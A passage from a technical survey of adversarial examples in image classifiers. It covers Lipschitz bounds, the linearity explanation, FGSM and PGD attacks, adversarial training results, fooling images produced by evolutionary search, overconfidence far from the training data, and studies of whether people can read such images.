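This product leaves out the pooling layers and the layers that normalise contrast. Max pooling can increase distances, but only if the pooling windows overlap, as Avant and Morgansen (2021) pointed out in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*. Szegedy and colleagues had argued that it never does. With 3 by 3 windows that move two positions at a time, one value can be the largest in four windows. Raising it by 0.1 then raises four outputs by 0.1 each, a change of length 0.2, so the constant is 2. AlexNet has three such pooling layers, which bring the limit to about 6.3 million, still without the normalisation layers.

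To see what such a limit means for labels, suppose that the highest logit is m above the second highest. A change of length d in the list of logits closes this gap fastest if it lowers the first and raises the second equally, by d/√2 each, which closes the gap by √2·d. The label therefore cannot change as long as

‖r‖ < m / (√2·L),

the guaranteed radius given by Brau and colleagues. For m = 10 and L = 790,000, this radius is about 0.000009. The perturbations that produced ostriches had a length of about 2.5, which is 0.0065 times the square root of AlexNet's 150,528 input values. The limit thus leaves ample room for adversarial examples.

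A large product of layer constants doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, because the product can greatly exceed the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two coordinates by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The product equals the true constant only when each layer sends the direction it stretches most into the direction the next layer stretches most. Szegedy and colleagues said that large upper bounds do not imply adversarial examples, and that their analysis does not explain transfer.

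Later measurements found that the product was far larger than the actual amplification. Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied the five convolutional layers of another trained copy of AlexNet. The product of the layers' limits was about 2,510, but the greatest amplification they found very close to any of 500 photographs was 1.44. They attributed the gap to misalignment between layers and the tendency of ReLU and pooling to shrink distances. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two layers, so no efficient method is likely to exist. For small networks with only two inputs, they closely approximated the true value by testing a grid of points. With four layers, the product was 33 and the grid estimate was 6.6; with ten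 layers, they were 19,248 and 17.1.

Zou and colleagues also compared a million random pairs of ImageNet photographs. The distance between two photographs' outputs was at most 0.0073 times the distance between the photographs themselves. The network can therefore amplify a change in the steepest direction near a photograph about 200 times as much as it amplifies the difference between two photographs. Moving images along these steepest directions by around 1% of their length was enough to fool AlexNet. These measurements are more direct evidence of instability than the product of 790,000, and they help explain why ordinary test images do not reveal the problem.

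Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising each layer's limit during training, arguing that small limits guarantee that there are no adversarial examples. But the guarantee also depends on the gap m. Dividing all of AlexNet's logits by 790,000 would reduce the limit to 1 without changing any label, but it would shrink the gaps by the same factor and leave the radius unchanged. Brau and colleagues therefore stress that a network needs both a small constant and training that enlarges the gaps.

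Researchers have since turned the suggestion into a working method. They build layers from orthogonal matrices, which preserve all lengths, so each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the product of these constants is also 1. For a long time this worked only for small networks, mostly with up to 32 million weights. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained networks of this type with one to two billion weights on ImageNet. At a radius of 1, these networks raised the share of images whose label was both correct and guaranteed by up to 8% over earlier networks of the same kind. The method does not carry over directly to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with guarantees at comparable radii.

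### The guess about rare but dense pockets

Szegedy and colleagues tried to explain how networks could do so well on new images when each of those images had a misclassified neighbour. They guessed that adversarial examples form "pockets" of very low probability, which random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit. These pockets would be too rare to turn up in a test set but "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so virtually every test image would have one nearby. They said they did not have a deep understanding of how often adversarial examples occur.

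Tanay and Griffin constructed a classifier that behaves like this. It labels numbers as positive or negative, getting every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random from an interval is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier makes no errors in a random test. Yet every test number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, so there is always an adversarial example nearby. The guess is therefore coherent, but, as Tanay and Griffin objected, it does not explain why a network would learn such a strange rule.

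Taken literally, the comparison with rational numbers also conflicts with the Lipschitz analysis in the same paper. If the top logit is ahead by m, every image within a distance of m/(√2·L) gets the same label. This radius may be tiny, but it is greater than zero, so a small region around each correctly classified image contains no adversarial examples. The analysis is compatible with the weaker claim that many small pockets of adversarial examples lie slightly farther away.

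Evidence since 2013 also counts against small pockets. Tabacof and Valle added random noise to 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers and checked whether the wrong label survived. Eliminating it completely took noise considerably stronger than the original perturbation, so the images were not isolated points. The regions around the original images were even more stable. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), Gu and Rigazio also found the pockets relatively large and locally continuous. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced a faster attack that takes a single gradient step, and reports that almost any sufficiently large step in the right direction works.

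The small effect of random noise can also be explained without pockets. Tanay and Griffin proposed that the boundary between two classes lies close to the data and can even be flat. In a space with many dimensions, a random change is unlikely to point towards such a boundary. The MNIST figures allow a rough check. A distortion of 0.06 over 784 pixels has a length of about 1.7. If a flat boundary lies at that distance from an image, a perturbation of that length in the right direction can reach it. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 is about 17 times as large overall, but it would cross the boundary only about 5% of the time. Even with boundaries to nine other digits, many noisy images would keep their labels.

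Szegedy and colleagues reported their findings about units and about perturbations without deriving either from the other. Their linear MNIST models have adversarial examples but no hidden units, so adversarial examples can exist without a code spread over many units. The Lipschitz analysis does not connect the two findings either. Rotating a layer's axes does not change the largest singular value of its weight matrix, so the analysis gives the same limit whether meaning lies in single units or in random directions.

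## Linearity and high dimension as the first explanation, from 2014

The 2013 experiments did not explain why a tiny change can flip a label or why the same change often fools other networks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that networks behave too much like weighted sums, and that images have so many pixels that small changes to all of them add up. This contradicted a common guess that deep networks are too non-linear, so that their outputs change erratically between training images.

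### How small changes add up

Take a readout that is a weighted sum of the pixel values, ⟨w, x⟩. Adding a perturbation η changes it by ⟨w, η⟩, the sum of the products wᵢηᵢ. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, each product is at most ε|wᵢ|. It reaches this maximum when ηᵢ is +ε for a positive weight and −ε for a negative one. The best perturbation is therefore

η = ε · sign(w), which shifts the readout by ε · Σ|wᵢ| = ε·m·n,

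where n is the number of pixel values and m the average size of a weight. The maximum norm of η stays at ε however many pixels there are, but the shift grows in proportion to n. With random signs, most of the products cancel, and the typical shift is only about ε·m·√n.

The table gives both shifts for weights of size 0.01 and ε = 1/255, the smallest step in an image with 256 brightness levels.

| Input | Pixel values | Shift with signs matched to the weights | Typical shift with random signs |
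|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.031 | 0.0011 |
| Small colour photograph, 32 by 32 | 3,072 | 0.12 | 0.0022 |
| ImageNet photograph, 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 5.9 | 0.015 |

For the ImageNet photograph, matching the signs makes the shift 388 times as large. If the readout is the gap between two classes' logits, a shift of 5.9 raises the second class's probability from 1% to about 79%. The same arithmetic applies to any linear readout of the pixels, including a class score, a single first-layer unit before its ReLU, or a random mixture of such units.

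A camera that stores 256 levels discards differences smaller than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should ignore changes that small. A linear model responds to whichever signal matches its weights, even when other signals in the image are much stronger. Goodfellow and colleagues compared this to "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message in a picture.

High dimension alone is not enough, however. Suppose two classes differ by 0.1 at every one of the 150,528 pixel values, always in the direction of the weight's sign. Their readouts are then about 150 apart, and a shift of 5.9 hardly matters. Adding pixels would increase both numbers in the same proportion. The argument works only if the gap between the classes' readouts is small compared with Σ|wᵢ|, which happens when many weights fall on pixels where the classes barely differ, or when the differences cancel.

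Trained linear models do have this weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits. A perturbation with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. To people, the pattern of signs they added looked unrelated to 3s or 7s.

### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network is not a weighted sum, but its designers choose components that behave almost linearly, such as ReLUs, because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the network's loss J as if it were linear around the image x with correct label y:

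J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + ⟨∇ₓJ, η⟩.

Here ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. It takes the place of w in the linear argument, so the perturbation that raises the approximate loss most, with no pixel changing by more than ε, is

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It needs only one gradient per image, whereas the L-BFGS attack of 2013 had to solve an optimisation problem for each one. FGSM changes every pixel where the gradient isn't zero by the full allowance ε, rather than looking for the smallest perturbation that works.

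Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on several models, including maxout networks and radial basis function (RBF) networks. Units in a maxout network output the largest of several weighted sums. In an RBF network, a class score is high only near one learned point and falls towards zero elsewhere. The researchers rescaled CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, to a standard deviation of about 0.5.

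| Model and data | ε | Errors on altered images | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax classifier, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF network, MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

An ε of 0.25 on MNIST is a visible change, about four times the distortion that L-BFGS needed. Goodfellow and colleagues justified it by noting that each pixel essentially records ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits easily. The network's errors on these images are therefore real failures.

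The RBF network supports the linearity explanation, because the one clearly non-linear model was also the one that had low confidence when it was wrong. But RBF networks generalise poorly, and the deeper versions tested had high error even on the training images. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" concludes that models that are easy to train are also easy to perturb.

Two other remedies also failed. Averaging the outputs of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1% of the altered digits when the attack targeted the whole group, and 87.9% when it targeted just one member. A model that had learned to represent the digits themselves as well as their labels misclassified only 0.88% of ordinary digits but 97.5% of altered ones.

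### Adversarial training and transfer in 2014

FGSM takes little compute, which made adversarial training practical. Goodfellow and colleagues minimized the average of two losses, one on each ordinary image and one on its FGSM version, and recomputed the perturbation as the network changed. The maxout network's error on FGSM digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. A larger network trained this way averaged 0.78% error on ordinary digits over five runs, compared with 1.14% for a network of the same size without adversarial training.

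Training with random noise did not have this effect. A network trained on digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of the FGSM digits. This fits the linear argument, since the effects of random changes mostly cancel out and rarely produce a difficult input.

The first-layer weights also changed. Goodfellow and colleagues thought the adversarially trained network's filters looked more localised and interpretable, though they judged this only by eye. The network was still confident in its remaining mistakes, with an average confidence of 81.4%.

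They explained transfer by noting that a perturbation needs only a positive inner product with a model's gradient and enough length to fool the model. A perturbation made for one network will therefore often fool another with a similar gradient. They proposed that the gradients are similar because all networks trained on a task resemble the linear classifier for that task, and that this classifier comes out much the same when trained on different halves of the data.

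If the linear explanation is right, models should also agree on the wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues altered digits to fool a maxout network and gave them to a linear softmax classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. An RBF network and the maxout network agreed in 54.3% of such cases. The higher agreement with the linear model supports the explanation, but agreement alone is weak evidence, because any two classifiers are likely to confuse digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9.

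Transfer also has limits that the proposal does not predict. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) compared convolutional networks called ResNets with vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how to combine information across them. Perturbations computed for one type did not fool the other, even when both were trained on the same images. If both closely resembled the same linear classifier, the perturbations should have transferred.

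### Tests of the linear explanation

A ReLU network is exactly linear, apart from a constant, as long as no unit switches between zero and a positive value. Each switch starts a new linear region with its own gradient. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an algorithm for finding exactly where a straight line through the input space crosses from one region to another. The algorithm cuts the line at the points where the first layer's units switch, then cuts each piece where the next layer's units switch, and so on through the network.

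They applied it to the line from a test image to its FGSM version, which the network labelled differently. The line crossed many regions, whereas it would have stayed in one if the network were exactly linear around the image. For a normally trained network, the FGSM direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of length as a random direction, with an interquartile range of 0.99 to 1.76.

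Many regions need not matter if their gradients are similar, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradients along the line with the gradient at the original image. The average difference was over 250%. They concluded that the assumption behind the linear explanation is false.

Their results rule out exact linearity and cast doubt on whether one gradient describes the whole path to the adversarial image. But FGSM works whenever the loss rises enough along the direction of its step. A 250% difference in the gradient could arise if the gradient kept its direction and became 3.5 times as long, which would make the attack stronger. It could also come from changes in the gradient at right angles to the path, which would not affect the attack.

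In a second finding, networks trained to resist perturbations had up to five times fewer linear regions than ordinary ones along the same distance. They were therefore more linear, which is harder to reconcile with the claim that networks are too linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur left open whether the greater linearity causes the robustness or results from it. The formula ε·Σ|wᵢ| suggests that vulnerability depends on the size of the slope. With weights of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the shift would fall from 5.9 to 0.059, but the readout would be just as linear.

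Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, proved that much weaker linearity is enough. They studied fully connected networks with random weights, as they are before training. Their simplest case has two layers and one output:

f(x) = Σ aᵢ σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩),

where σ is the function each unit applies, such as ReLU, and the sign of f(x) is the label. The input has d entries and length √d. The attack subtracts a multiple of the gradient from x if f(x) is positive and adds it if f(x) is negative. As the number of inputs and units grows, the probability that the sign flips approaches 1, while the length of the step becomes negligible compared with that of x.

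With these random weights, the typical sizes of the output and its gradient do not grow with d. A step whose length also stays roughly constant as d grows can therefore change the output by as much as the output's own value. For d = 150,528, the input has length 388, so a step of length 4 would be about 1% of that.

The proof shows only that f is approximately linear along the gradient, not in every direction around x, so it is compatible with the many regions that Sotoudeh and Thakur counted. Because the theorem concerns networks with random weights, it also means that adversarial examples do not require overfitting or any training. But the theorem covers only the L2 norm, and training could in principle remove the weakness. Montanari and Wu cite a separate proof that some trained two-layer ReLU networks are also fragile if the training set is small compared with the input dimension.

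### Arguments from high-dimensional geometry

Another explanation does not depend on how the classifier works. Suppose each input has n independent entries drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a classifier misclassifies 1% of inputs. How far is a typical input from the nearest error?

In high dimensions, the nearest error is surprisingly close. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a set with 1% of the probability has the fewest inputs near it when its boundary is flat. Even then, half of all inputs lie within a distance of 2.33 from the set, and 99% lie within 4.65. These distances don't depend on n, but the length of a typical input is about √n. For n = 150,528, a change of 0.6% of that length is enough to reach an error from half of all inputs, and 1.2% is enough from 99%.

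Gilmer et al. and Shafahi et al. developed arguments of this kind in 2018. According to Montanari and Wu's summary, these arguments apply when the data have an isoperimetric property, as points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere do. Most inputs are then close to the boundary between two classes, provided each class has more than a negligible share of the probability.

Photographs are not spread out like this, and the argument fails if the classes form tight clusters that are far apart, because a boundary halfway between them is far from nearly every input. If the argument did hold for photographs, it would apply to any classifier with a 1% error rate, including a person. Montanari and Wu also point out that the geometry can explain why adversarial examples are everywhere but not why a single gradient step finds them so easily.

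### Projected gradient descent and stronger adversarial training

FGSM is a good attack only if the gradient at the original image remains a useful guide across the whole step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a method that recomputes the gradient as it goes. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, starts from a random point within the allowed distance of x and repeats

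xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇J(xᵗ, y))).

Each step changes the pixels by α. The projection Π then moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2 brightness levels each and a limit of 8. A pixel that starts at its original value can reach the limit in four steps, and later steps can move it back if the gradient changes sign.

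They described adversarial training as one problem inside another:

minimise over the weights θ: the average over images of max J(θ, x + δ, y), where δ ranges over all allowed perturbations.

The inner problem is to find the worst perturbation of each image, and the outer problem is to make the network do well on the perturbed images. In practice, one runs PGD on each batch of images and updates the weights on the results. The theorem that justifies this shortcut assumes that the loss is smooth and that the inner problem is solved exactly. Neither assumption holds for ReLU networks trained with PGD, but the loss on adversarial images still fell steadily during training.

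To check whether PGD was missing much worse perturbations, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, often nearly at right angles to one another, but with very similar final losses. They conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies on gradients, though they could not rule out rare, isolated perturbations that are much worse.

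| Attack on the adversarially trained network | MNIST accuracy, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10 accuracy, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Strongest PGD attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |

An ordinarily trained network of the same design had only 6.4% accuracy on MNIST under FGSM. The robust network's result shows that adversarial examples of this size are not inevitable on MNIST, whatever the geometry of spheres implies. The limit on pixel changes was also fairly close to the largest sensible one, since an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every digit into the same grey square. On CIFAR-10, robust training lowered accuracy on unaltered images, which was 95.2% for the same type of network with ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues also found that robustness requires a larger network. Very small networks trained against PGD assigned every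 image to the same class.

Training on FGSM alone can fail completely. Mądry and colleagues observed that when ε is large, the network adapts to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and stays vulnerable to PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) measured this on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

| Limit used with FGSM training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
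|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90.81% | 74.72% |
| 4/255 | 87.86% | 61.58% |
| 8/255 | 84.89% | 0.00% |

The linear approximation is therefore good enough for training at 2/255 and 4/255 but not at 8/255. These results also weaken the 2014 evidence for adversarial training. The error rate fell from 89.4% to 17.9% when the network was tested on the same single-step attack it had trained on, which is little evidence that it could resist stronger attacks.

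### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary training still gives no protection. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), two face-recognition networks without a defence had test accuracies of 95.8% and 95.0%. AutoAttack, with perturbations limited to 0.031 (about 8/255), reduced both networks' accuracy to zero on 1,024 images.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, uses AutoAttack so that results are comparable. Three of AutoAttack's four attacks use gradients, and the fourth uses only the network's outputs. The resulting robust accuracy is an upper limit, because an attack designed for a particular defence may succeed more often. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from such attacks.

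*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard has 75.28% robust accuracy against perturbations limited to 8/255, and 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images. Its robust accuracy is far above the 45.8% of 2017, but the model dates from 2024 and still fails on nearly a quarter of the images under attack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reached a similar 74% by choosing network size and amount of training data more efficiently.

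Progress on ImageNet, with the smaller limit of 4/255, has come mainly from scale. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a network with a billion weights on more than a billion images from the web. To save computation, they used small images and single-step attacks for most of the training, then full-size images and three-step PGD at the end. They report 71.0% robust accuracy and 83.9% accuracy on unaltered images. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, raised robust accuracy to 71.54% with the help of artificially generated images. Both robust figures are well above the 62.12% of the leaderboard's best model.

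Making a network robust still lowers its ordinary accuracy. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones and found none that matched the best ordinary model on unaltered images. On ImageNet, the robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models with the same architecture. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a study of 21 robust ImageNet classifiers, reports that a network with high robust accuracy does not necessarily sort images as people do.

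Small perturbations also cause errors in models that answer questions about images or describe them. Many of these models process images with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compared an ordinary CLIP encoder with adversarially trained ones. On one benchmark, the model with the ordinary encoder scored 75.5 on unaltered images, 28.4 with perturbations of up to 4/255 and 26.3 with up to 8/255. With an encoder from the large-scale adversarial training that Wang and colleagues introduced, the scores were 72.4, 57.8 and 45.3. Adversarial training preserved much of the performance under attack but lowered the score on unaltered images by about three points. These encoders are public, so an attacker can compute their gradients. Against a commercial model with secret weights, an attacker would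 have to rely on transfer or repeated queries, and these scores do not measure how often that would work.

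## Unrecognisable images that networks label with near certainty, from 2014

An adversarial perturbation changes a real image as little as possible. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) instead searched, without starting from a real image, for any picture that a network would assign to a chosen class with high confidence. They had hoped for recognisable pictures, but most of the results looked like television static or abstract patterns. They called these fooling images.

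### Evolving a picture for every class

Nguyen and colleagues attacked LeNet, a small convolutional network that misclassified only 0.94% of MNIST digits, and a copy of AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Their main tool was an evolutionary algorithm, which alters images at random and keeps the ones that score best. It needs only the network's output percentages, not its gradient.

The algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps an archive with one place per class, which holds the image that has scored highest for that class so far. It repeats four steps:

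1. Pick an image from the archive at random.
2. Alter it at random.
3. Run the new image through the network to get its confidence for every class.
4. Put the new image in the archive for each class where it beats the current champion.

One run therefore searches for all 1,000 ImageNet classes at once, and an image that evolved for one kind of lizard can become the starting point for another.

The results depend heavily on how the algorithm stores an image. The direct encoding stores each pixel separately, using 784 numbers in total for a digit and 196,608 for an ImageNet picture. Each number is set randomly at first and starts with a 10% chance of changing in a mutation, which halves every 1,000 generations. Because the numbers change independently, the images look like static.

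The other encoding uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates (x, y) and outputs its colour. Running it at every position produces a whole picture. Its units apply functions such as sines and Gaussians. A Gaussian of x has the same value on both sides of its centre, which makes the picture symmetrical, and a sine of y makes it repeat from top to bottom. Evolution changes the CPPN's weights, connections and functions. People had already used this encoding on the website Picbreeder to breed pictures that both they and AlexNet could recognise.

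Nguyen and colleagues also used gradient ascent to maximise a class's softmax output, a form of activation maximisation. They started from the average ImageNet picture plus slight noise and followed the gradient until the network's confidence in the class reached 99.99%. These images were mostly unrecognisable too. Penalties that favoured smoother images made them easier to recognise but slightly lowered the confidence.

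| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet, MNIST | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

On MNIST, every run with the direct encoding took fewer than 50 generations to produce an image for each digit that the network labelled with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, the direct encoding failed for most classes but reached at least 99% confidence for 45. The CPPN images' median confidence of 88.11% is close to AlexNet's confidence on real photographs it classifies correctly (86.7%) and far above its confidence on those it misclassifies (33.7%). A confidence threshold that accepts correctly classified photographs would therefore also accept many fooling images.

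### Parts without a whole

The CPPN images contain some features of the classes they were evolved to match. The one for "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, the one for "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the one for "remote control" has a grid of buttons. On MNIST, images for 1 tend to have vertical bars, and images for 2 tend to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. Features that distinguish a class from the others are enough to produce high confidence, so selection does not favour adding the rest of the object.

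Many images repeat the same element. The repetition could just be a product of how CPPNs generate images, so Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand. In many images, confidence fell slightly, so the extra copies had been raising it. A network that relied on an object's overall shape should have been less confident when elements were repeated this way, since such repetition is rare in photographs. They concluded that networks tend to learn low- and middle-level features rather than global structure. The test supports this for the images they edited, but they did not report how many they tried or the average drop in confidence.

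The evolutionary algorithm was least successful with cats and dogs. ImageNet has many classes for them, so the network was trained on more images of these animals and may be harder to fool. An image with features of one small dog may also raise the scores of similar breeds, which prevents any one of them from getting a high percentage. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

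Some fooling images transfer to other networks. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same top label to 64.4% of the CPPN images evolved for one of them, but both gave that label with at least 99% confidence for only 6.1% of the images. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different architecture, the labels matched for 17.3% to 20.7% of images, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. The networks therefore share some of the features that evolution exploits, but much of the extreme confidence is specific to the network under attack. Evolution still reached 90% confidence for 231 classes when it targeted the averaged output of three networks.

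### Training on the fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether adding a class for fooling images and retraining would protect a network. For MNIST, they put 6,000 CPPN images into an eleventh class and trained a second network. They then evolved new images to fool that network, added some of them to the class and trained again, repeating the process up to a fifteenth network. By then about a quarter of the training images were fooling images. Median confidence in the newly evolved images fell to 72.5% for the fourth network but was back at 99.15% for the fifteenth.

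On ImageNet, one round of retraining with 9,000 fooling images cut the network's median confidence in new fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures into the new class for fooling images, although it had not been trained on pictures like them. It had learned to detect the style of CPPN images, which is easier to tell apart from photographs than from pen strokes. That explains the difference in results between the two datasets, but it limits the value of the defence, because an attacker can use another style.

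*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the defence but retrained only the last layer of each network. With CPPN images, AlexNet's median fell only from 90.8% to 84.0%, so the large drop in 2014 may have depended on retraining all the layers, though the two studies also used different numbers of images.

### Why a classifier can be certain about nonsense

Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that these networks are discriminative models, which learn p(y | x), the probability of each label y given the image x. Such models need boundaries between the classes but no information about which images are likely to occur. The region on one side of a boundary can be far larger than the part that contains photographs, and an image deep inside the region can get high confidence without resembling any photograph there.

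A one-dimensional example shows that this happens even when p(y | x) is exactly right. Suppose some measurement follows a normal distribution with mean 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, a standard deviation of 1 for both, and equal numbers of each. Then

p(cat | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x)).

At x = 1, a typical value for a cat, the probability that the input is a cat is 88%. At x = 5 it is 99.995%, although a cat is about 3,000 times less likely to measure 5 than 1. Both probabilities assume that the input is either a cat or a dog.

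An adversarial perturbation moves a photograph just across a nearby decision boundary, while a fooling image lies far from the photographs and often far from the boundary as well. Nguyen and colleagues noted that the linear explanation of perturbations also fits fooling images, because a roughly linear score keeps rising as an input moves away from the boundary.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune suggested that generative models, which learn the joint probability p(x, y), might be harder to fool. Such a model also provides p(x), so it could lower its confidence in the label for a very unlikely image. They could not test this because no generative model in 2014 worked well on data like ImageNet. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, cite later reports that generative models can also give high probability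 to images unlike their training data. Using p(x) therefore helps only if the model estimates it accurately for such images.

The contrast between discriminative and generative models is also less sharp than it looked in 2014. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) argues that discriminative models contain hidden generative information, which careful optimisation can turn into varied, recognisable pictures. If so, a fooling image shows what is enough to get a high score under a particular search method, rather than everything the network has learned about a class.

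### A proof for inputs far from the data

Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks are overconfident far from their training data. Take an input x and multiply all its values by a growing number α. A ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, and they are convex, so the ray αx cannot leave one and come back to it. Beyond some α it therefore stays in one region for good, where the logit of class k is

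fₖ(αx) = α⟨vₖ, x⟩ + aₖ.

Here vₖ and aₖ are fixed for that region. As α increases, the score of the class with the largest ⟨vₖ, x⟩ rises relative to every other score in proportion to α, so its softmax confidence approaches 100%. With ten classes, equal aₖ and a lead of 0.5 per unit of α, confidence is 15% at α = 1, 94% at α = 10 and 99.96% at α = 20.

The proof holds for almost every x, provided that no two classes have the same vₖ in a region, which is almost always true of a trained network. Rescaling the softmax afterwards does not help, because the top class's lead grows without limit. RBF networks, by contrast, give all classes nearly equal probabilities far from the data.

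However, pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, so α cannot grow indefinitely, and the theorem does not directly explain fooling images. Hein and colleagues therefore tested it on random noise. For their CIFAR-10 network, the median α needed for 99.9% confidence was 8.1, which produces values far outside the valid range. When they clipped these values to the range, the network still gave more than 95% confidence to 99.9% of the images. At α = 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the pixel values to 1, so the images are mostly white.

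Hein and colleagues also proposed a defence, which trains the network to give every class an equal percentage, both on noise images and on the highest-confidence image it can find near each one. On noise optimised to raise confidence, the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence fell from 100% to 11.2%, close to the minimum of 10%, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. Its average confidence on photographs of house numbers also fell, from 80.0% to 26.3%, but on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs from other classes, it stayed at 76.4%. They found it harder to reduce confidence on images with a structure similar to the training images.

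The theorem still applies to a network trained this way, because training does not change its architecture. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) changes the architecture by adding an extra class whose score is guaranteed to dominate far from the data. Nguyen and colleagues also added an extra class, but without that guarantee, and their network had to learn from examples what to reject.

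### Can people guess the label?

The researchers who called these images "unrecognisable" relied on their own impressions until Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested the description in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They showed about 200 people 48 CPPN fooling images and asked which of two labels a machine had chosen. One was AlexNet's label, and the other was drawn at random from the labels of the remaining images. People picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In other experiments, people chose from all 48 labels at once, and 88% of them matched AlexNet more often than chance. The result was similar when the question was "What is this?", with no mention of a machine. People also did better than chance with eight images of static.

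Zhou and Firestone suggested that fooling images share real visual features with their classes, which might also explain why such images transfer between networks. They did not claim that people see the images as members of those classes. A cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog, but a classifier cannot express this difference because it must output a label from its list.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found the agreement much weaker than it sounded. With 48 labels, a person who matched AlexNet on only two of 48 images counted as above chance. By this measure, 45% of people would agree with the network even if they couldn't see the images. The average person matched AlexNet on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% for guessing, and none of the 335 participants in the two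 48-label experiments matched it on a majority. A few images accounted for much of the agreement, including one for "chainlink fence" that looks like a chain-link fence.

The researchers then varied the wrong answers. One image, a fluorescent orange curve that the network labels "volcano", appeared with the options lighter, missile, table lamp and volcano, all of which can have such a curve. With options like these, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time across ten images, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With random options, they agreed 49.8% of the time. The researchers chose the difficult options because they resembled the images, which partly explains the low agreement. But the network could choose from all the labels, including these, and still assigned more than 99% confidence to one.

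Dujmović and colleagues also made new static images for AlexNet and another network, and people did no better than chance on these. Another experiment used 20 images that fooled ten networks at once. Any two networks agreed on the label more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time when the wrong options were difficult. This counts against the idea that fooling images transfer because they contain features that people also use to identify the class.

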